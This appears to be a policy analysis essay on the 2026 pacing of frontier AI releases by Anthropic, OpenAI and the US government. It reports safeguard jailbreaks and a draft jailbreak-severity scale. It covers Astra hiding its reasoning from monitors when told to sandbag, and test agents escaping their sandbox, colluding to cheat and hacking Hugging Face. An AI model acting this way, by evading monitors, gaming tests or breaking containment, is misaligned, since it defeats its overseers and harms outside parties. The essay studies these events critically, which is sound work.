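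Amodei later presented the same period as a sacrifice. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he defended Anthropic's record in October by saying that it had held Mythos back four months for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

Outsiders can't confirm the four-month figure. Mythos Preview was announced nine weeks before Fable 5 launched, so if the four months ended with that launch, they began in early February, about two months before the announcement. That is possible, since a leak had revealed the model's existence by March. When Fable 5 came out, Interconnects estimated that the model had been held back for more than two months after training, but it based this on the date of the April announcement and called the measure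 imperfect.

If Anthropic could otherwise have sold the model, a four-month delay would have used up 25% to 40% of its lead over many rivals. On June 2 the company expected many rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months, so its whole lead, counted from early February, would have been 10 to 16 months. The first rival could have caught up much sooner. Amodei wrote in November that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), in which case four months could be an entire lead.

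Anthropic gave up less by holding the model back if it lacked the chips to serve the public in the spring, as its critics suspected. It also earned some money from Mythos Preview, and after the wait it still had what Interconnects called "definitely the smartest model available to the general public". It plausibly gave up part of its lead, but not all of it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

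### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were out by early September. In June, Anthropic had hoped to narrow the biology safeguards as soon as possible, but it wrote in the new system card that it was keeping them unchanged and was still somewhat uncertain about its assessment. This is how an evidence-led limit should work, since Anthropic did not relax it just because three months had passed.

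In other respects the evidence had become more worrying. The new models were better at hacking than any Anthropic had released before. The company also raised its estimate of the risk that a model would cause a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain how its models behave. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests from users are a poor defence against this risk, since the user may have asked for something harmless. Anthropic released the models anyway because it judged that the risk was still low.

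Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The article cites a Financial Times report of concern within the British government. METR, another outside group, did test the new model's ability to speed up AI research. But the institute had made the most progress against Fable 5's safeguards, so its failure to get past the new model's safeguards would have been the most reassuring.

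On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. According to its launch announcement, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. In seven months, trusted access had grown from about 50 chosen partners to a programme open to applications. Fable 5.2, the public version, still had strong safeguards on both subjects.

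### The pause of November 2026

Three weeks later, on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches. He did not name the delayed models. The pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which the company had found did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. CyberScoop, which quotes the passage, also reports that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

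The pause on general release has no end date. It could end before January or continue long after training of the next model has begun. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes the six-week delay from the same essay as applying to that training. CyberScoop applied it to the release, which could have led many readers to think the pause would last six weeks.

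In principle, this is a better example of letting evidence set the pace than the training delay, because it will end when classifiers improve rather than on a set date. It applies only to the general release of new frontier models, so Fable 5.2 stays on sale and Anthropic can still give a new model to vetted partners, as it did in April.

The condition has the same weakness as the one Anthropic set for Mythos-class models in April. Amodei's wording doesn't specify a failure rate or a minimum period of attack, or require an outside tester to agree, so Anthropic will decide for itself when the classifiers are good enough. In June it met its earlier condition by blocking far more than it needed to, and it could try that again. Its decision to wait this time suggests that wider blocking would not have been enough, or would have made the new models much less useful.

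Anthropic already has most of what it would need to state a stricter condition. When Fable 5 returned after its suspension, Anthropic published a list of the harms its hacking classifiers were and were not meant to prevent. It also published an early draft of a scale of jailbreak severity, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. It could promise, for example, to resume general releases only after the UK institute had attacked the new classifiers for four weeks without finding a jailbreak above a stated level on that scale. Four weeks would be a demanding test, since two days was enough for serious progress in June, and anyone could see whether the company had passed.

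Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares, which had joined the stock market on November 19 after a record $81 billion initial public offering, rose about 7% when trading opened on the day of Amodei's essay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may become less patient if a rival launches a better model during the pause.

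## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: when a government set the pace

Anthropic decided for itself when to hold back Mythos Preview and when to pause its general releases. In June 2026 the US government made that kind of decision for two companies. It forced Fable 5 off the market three days after launch, and two weeks later persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at first. Both models were generally available by July 9. Officials said they were worried about hacking, but published almost none of the evidence behind either restriction.

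### The order of June 2

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a week before Fable 5 came out. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days.

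Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select, so the public could wait much longer. The length was a compromise, since an early draft allowed up to 90 days and technology companies wanted 14, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

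Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to lead the testing, but the June order gave the main role to security agencies. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

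The 60 days ran until August 1. Both of the government's interventions came in June, before the framework existed.

### Three days on the market

In the week of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify security flaws in software. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and was a partner in Project Glasswing. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026).

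Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The entertainment website We Got This Covered, relaying a Politico report, quotes a White House official who called export controls "a last resort" and said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

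The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the formal letter shortly after 5 p.m. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any country or "foreign person". This term included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

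An export control was a poor fit for the problem. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that the government feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models. But a flaw in a safeguard is just as useful to an American criminal, and the letter did not restrict American users. The letter also stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research, as Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California complained to Reuters.

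### What the Amazon report could prove

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a leading model.

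Anthropic later ran the comparison behind this argument and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

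If those results are right, attackers could still get everything in the report elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But the comparison used easy tasks, and a method that gets past the classifiers on those might also work for an attack that only a Mythos-class model can carry out. Haiku's performance would then be irrelevant. To find out, testers would have to try the same method on the hardest tasks. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't publish a test of that kind. The NSA's reported check doesn't settle the question either, because verifying that a bypass works doesn't show how much an attacker could gain from it.

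According to Anthropic, the US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Whatever its testers found did not prevent the release, but a private company's report led to the release being reversed within days.

### A new classifier and a list of promises

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. It blocks that method in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, on top of the wide blocking Fable 5 had at launch.

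The 99% figure is less informative than it looks because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the failed attempts. The bigger problem is that a classifier trained against one known method may not stop a new one.

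The government restored Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, first. On June 26 it let Anthropic give the model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick credited "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, citing a review of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

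Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording suggests that this praise covers the old safeguards too. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of protections that had not satisfied the department in June. CAISI's own account would clear this up, but the public has only Anthropic's summary.

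The technical fix was also only part of the settlement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, according to a letter from Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises may improve safety, but because of them, outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier alone would have been enough.

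### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Testers will nearly always find some way to get a forbidden answer, so a rule that blocks a release over any jailbreak would block nearly every release. A rule that blocks only for "serious" jailbreaks needs a common measure of severity, because otherwise the decision is left to whoever defines "serious".

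The scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon and other Glasswing partners has four parts. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The last column below applies the draft to Amazon's method, using what Anthropic has said about it.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster | Low, if Anthropic's comparison holds |
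| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Probably high |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already available online | Unclear |

The third score is a guess based on Fortune (2026), whose source said Anthropic had called the jailbreak relatively simple. That simplicity may have reassured the company but alarmed the officials, since many people can use an easy bypass.

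The draft does not explain how to combine the four scores, and the method affects how jailbreaks rank. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3. A trivial trick that gives an attacker nothing new might score 0, 2, 3 and 3, while a universal jailbreak that takes experts weeks to build might score 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both average 2. Multiplying the scores gives 0 for the trick and 9 for the jailbreak, which reflects the danger much better. The draft also does not specify a score at which a developer should delay or withdraw a model. It promises an immediate response only to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

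Two of the scores can also change while the model stays the same. Discoverability rises sharply if somebody posts the method online. Capability gain falls whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so the scale has the same weakness as safety policies that measure risk relative to competitors. A government using the scale would do better to compare each jailbreak with a fixed list of tasks as well as with the models available at the time.

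### GPT-5.6: 20 customers for 13 days

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

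The preview began on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and called the change "bad news".

Nobody has described a specific flaw that prompted the request. The concern was the model's general hacking ability, and OpenAI's evidence on that was mixed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also said that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave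 this uncertainty as a reason for "a phased release". That reason fits poorly with Altman's statement, so it is unclear how much caution OpenAI would have shown without being asked.

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Twenty approved companies could help with that, but evidence on misuse had to come from attacks on the model. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of chip time for automated attacks, and human testers were to continue for another two weeks. CAISI also ran tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The 13 days therefore helped mainly by adding testing time, which OpenAI could have had without releasing the model.

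OpenAI announced on July 7 that general release would follow on July 9. A source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that timing was entirely up to the companies. If the official is right, OpenAI waited for an approval that did not officially exist, and a company in that position has no formal refusal to appeal.

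OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and defenders. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the point about defenders still holds. Fable 5's suspension illustrates it better than OpenAI's preview does, because Glasswing's foreign partners, some of which run essential services, lost Mythos 5 as well and were still waiting when American companies got it back.

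### What started and ended each restriction

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of restriction | Compulsory export control | Request that OpenAI accepted |
| Evidence that started it | Amazon's report of a jailbreak, reportedly verified by the NSA | General hacking ability; no specific flaw disclosed |
| Was that evidence public? | No, only Anthropic's description of it | Partly, through OpenAI's own test results |
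| Evidence that ended it | A new classifier and tests by CAISI, along with promises from Anthropic | Further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials |
| Was that evidence public? | Only Anthropic's summary | No |
| Time from restriction to general availability | 19 days | 13 days |

The government has not shown that the tests decided the outcome in either case, though they may have. It never said what result would satisfy it, so nobody can check whether the models met a standard or the two sides just reached a deal. No public account connects the government's decision on GPT-5.6 with METR's published finding that Sol often cheated.

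Some secrecy is justified. Publishing Amazon's method would have helped attackers, and a developer that knew the questions in a classified test could train its model to pass them. But the government could have published a severity score, the number of tests and who ran them without revealing the method.

### The case for an outside gate

A government can make every company wait, which no single company can do. If Anthropic alone delays a model, its customers can go to OpenAI. If both must pass the same test, neither gains by skipping it, and a disappointing result is easier to admit. A government can also act when a company disagrees. Amodei refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove, so if the danger had been as great as officials believed, only a binding order could have stopped the release.

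Even critics of the June interventions accept part of this. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

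However, the government did not treat rivals alike in June. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout Fable 5's suspension, although Anthropic found that it could identify the same flaws. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could easily withdraw, also stayed on sale. The government intervened with OpenAI two weeks later, though more mildly, which suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic.

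### The case against this one

A company can't prepare to meet a standard that hasn't been stated. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and still lost the model in an afternoon. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

Case-by-case talks also favour companies that can afford to keep experts in Washington, and they let officials ask for things unrelated to the problem at hand. Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models created uncertainty about its planned share sale. That gave the company good reason to settle quickly, whether or not it thought the demands were sensible.

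Control over the customer list may be the most worrying part. Two weeks with a better model is valuable to a software company, and nobody outside the process knows why the first 20 customers qualified. The Center for American Progress imagines a government secretly giving only one political party early access before an election. There is no evidence that this administration has done so, but under the present arrangement there might not be any even if it had. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Its director decides which models the process covers, and the agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report cited in *AISN #75*.

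An outside check on releases seems worth having, but most of its value depends on rules that these two restrictions lacked. Companies that know the test in advance can fix their models before launch, and they have less reason to rush if they know their rivals face the same test.

### From the August framework to the accord

The administration presented its finished framework to leading developers on August 4 but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the contents from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and several officials, rather than a single agency,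 run the review.

Two reported details would improve on earlier testing. The government wants versions as close to launch-ready as possible, which avoids the problem of testing early checkpoints. Developers' employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. If the government enforces that limit, the review would slow a company's internal use of a new model, which most outside checks don't cover.

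Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework, even though their release can't be undone and Chinese versions are close behind the American leaders. Smaller developers, however, worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress made a similar criticism.

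On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that developers of leading models should have four layers of control:

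- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, and none of its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a model to reach a set result before release. A bad report from the outside auditor could still make it harder for a board to approve a launch. No binding federal rule on releases appears to have followed by early December 2026, though members of Congress have proposed some. California already enforces a law that holds developers to their own published frameworks.

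The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so these are mainly powers to intervene afterwards, as Lutnick did with Fable 5. But the Commission acts under a published law, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

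## OpenAI's Astra: slowed when a danger could not be ruled out

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its most important upcoming model, because of a threshold in its own safety policy. After several days of tests, it concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the policy's Critical level for hacking. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). No government is known to have demanded the delay. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had told the administration about it voluntarily.

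OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out a danger, though it had no firm evidence of one. Six months earlier, it had relied on indirect tests when it released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. This time it treated the model as dangerous until it knew more.

### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI slowed down that summer because of the finding about Astra and because its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. The finding and the break-in led to different pauses, which OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and in its later update on Astra.

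| Work that OpenAI stopped | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July break-in | Resumed case by case under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The July break-in | Resumed after two weeks |
| Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | The August 6 finding | Many workloads still paused on August 18 |
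| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI wanted a more secure set-up and better evidence of how its models behave | Restarted on August 28 |
| Astra's public release | The August 6 finding | Began on September 3 |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

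Outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed, because OpenAI had never published a launch date. Astra came out 27 days after the announcement, but if OpenAI had planned to launch in early September anyway, customers lost nothing.

### The evidence that Astra had reached Critical

On September 1, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold, which roughly means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives most of the evidence.

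Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with a different one that it remembered. So OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

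OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, both widely used and well protected. They supervised the model but gave it no hints. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting with an ordinary user's permissions, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

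The security company Irregular found a smaller advance. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI chose the stricter label for Astra, which required safeguards even for its own employees' use of the model. A company that wanted to launch quickly could have argued that Astra was only High, citing Irregular's results and the fact that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI's choice is good evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

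### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first only to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered launch frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon.

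OpenAI did not name a result that the first organisations had to produce before everyone else got access. The main safety decision was therefore the company's judgment, before September 3, that its safeguards were good enough.

The limits on hacking were stricter and had no end date. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a level of access called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write exploits to prove that flaws were real, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Defenders need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals can use them too. In a separate test of advanced hacking, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests, even with Daybreak Blue.

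OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, it accepted more false alarms to launch sooner. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also stop some businesses and government agencies from fixing their own weaknesses.

### What made the release acceptable

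A change in safeguards explains why OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI still judged Astra under its existing thresholds, and the evidence about Astra's abilities had become more worrying. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and by September it was convinced that it had. According to the system card, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which had read an internal report that is only partly public.

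OpenAI tested the safeguards against criminals and against the model's own misbehaviour. On a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's attack programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. The comparison also excludes the classifiers that protect the public version. Four private companies attacked Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them.

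OpenAI tested for misbehaviour by giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere.

Astra did worse than Sol on one important measure, how reliably OpenAI could monitor its reasoning. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions. Astra could control what it wrote in this text much better than Sol could. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that if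 Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar change. It estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Monitors can't read reasoning that isn't written down. The institute had limited time and did not complete its tests of how Astra behaves as an agent.

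OpenAI replied that Astra hid its reasoning mostly when told to, and that monitors that also had access to the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage. It found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text. These points are fair, but OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in tests, and OpenAI had also found that Astra would be better than Sol at deceiving such tests if it tried.

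The framework made OpenAI build and test safeguards before launching a dangerous model. But it requires only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and, like Anthropic's condition for releasing a Mythos-class model, specifies no failure rate.

### Anthropic's position in the same month

On August 14, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. In it, the company said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report. Axios observed that the two companies seemed to have switched roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

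Anthropic also disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, employees used it "heavily" for coding, long tasks and producing data. The company described it as one of many exploratory models that it trains but does not intend to sell. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

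The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability, it led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz thought there could be good reasons to hold Model 2 back. It might be too specialised to be useful to the public, or too dangerous, or its release might help rivals advance.

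Keeping Model 2 inside the company protected the public from people who might misuse it, but did not address what the model might do by itself while employees relied on it. A rule about public release would not apply to this internal use.

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. He therefore doubts the company's argument that it would notice if its models began to behave dangerously.

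The contrast with OpenAI was also smaller than it looked in August, because Anthropic disclosed on September 1 that it had stopped some training too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk training was still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

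Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, thought the company's pause was a positive sign and a possible guide for handling such problems in future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered it a legitimate effort, and said OpenAI would have lost more researchers without it. The company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other senior people had recently left. If Freedman is right, employees can counter customers' pressure for speed by pushing a company towards caution. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's behaviour from inside the company.

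Mowshowitz wrote that both companies seemed to have made good decisions about what to release and when, given what they knew. He was less impressed by their written rules, because he expected either company to change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that looked harmless.

### A break-in before any release

The Hugging Face incident began as a safety test. In July, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks, and reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It ran many copies of the models as agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

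METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

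Most of this effort was pointless because the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would reject it. Many joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later traced their incidents partly to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model that cheating is rewarded (Fortune (2026)).

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until July 20. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

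A release gate could not have prevented the break-in. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The danger came from the tests that supply evidence for a release, because testers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public models would probably have prevented the incident, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the break-in, so the second claim benefits from hindsight. METR and Redwood did not check the monitoring claim because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour.

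Other developers have this problem too. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. The Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside a test environment.

Developers can require safety checks earlier, before training runs and internal use. OpenAI now requires new Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them, and then restricts their use for an initial period. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the August decision on Astra, this rule makes doubt a reason to stop, but it also sets a deadline. The rule only works if the monitor raises an alert, and Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding alerts.

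### Whether public release is still the main barrier

After the break-in, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," according to Axios. A capable model with bad aims could do damage before launch, so some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

The main reply is that most misuse still requires access to the model. OpenAI distinguishes between a criminal using Astra and Astra acting without permission, and says only the second is a danger during development as well as after release. A gang can't get help with an attack from a model that only OpenAI's employees can use, unless it recruits an insider or steals the weights. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore convincing about accidents but much less so about crime.

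Release also makes accidents more likely, because many more copies of the model run, on computers the developer doesn't control. But each internal copy may be more dangerous, because it may have weaker safeguards and it works close to the developer's weights and training systems. A company therefore needs one gate before internal use and another before release, and passing the first can't show that a model is safe for millions of strangers to use.

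Internal access can also be wider than it sounds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months of exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. The law may not cover internal models well. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the hacking.

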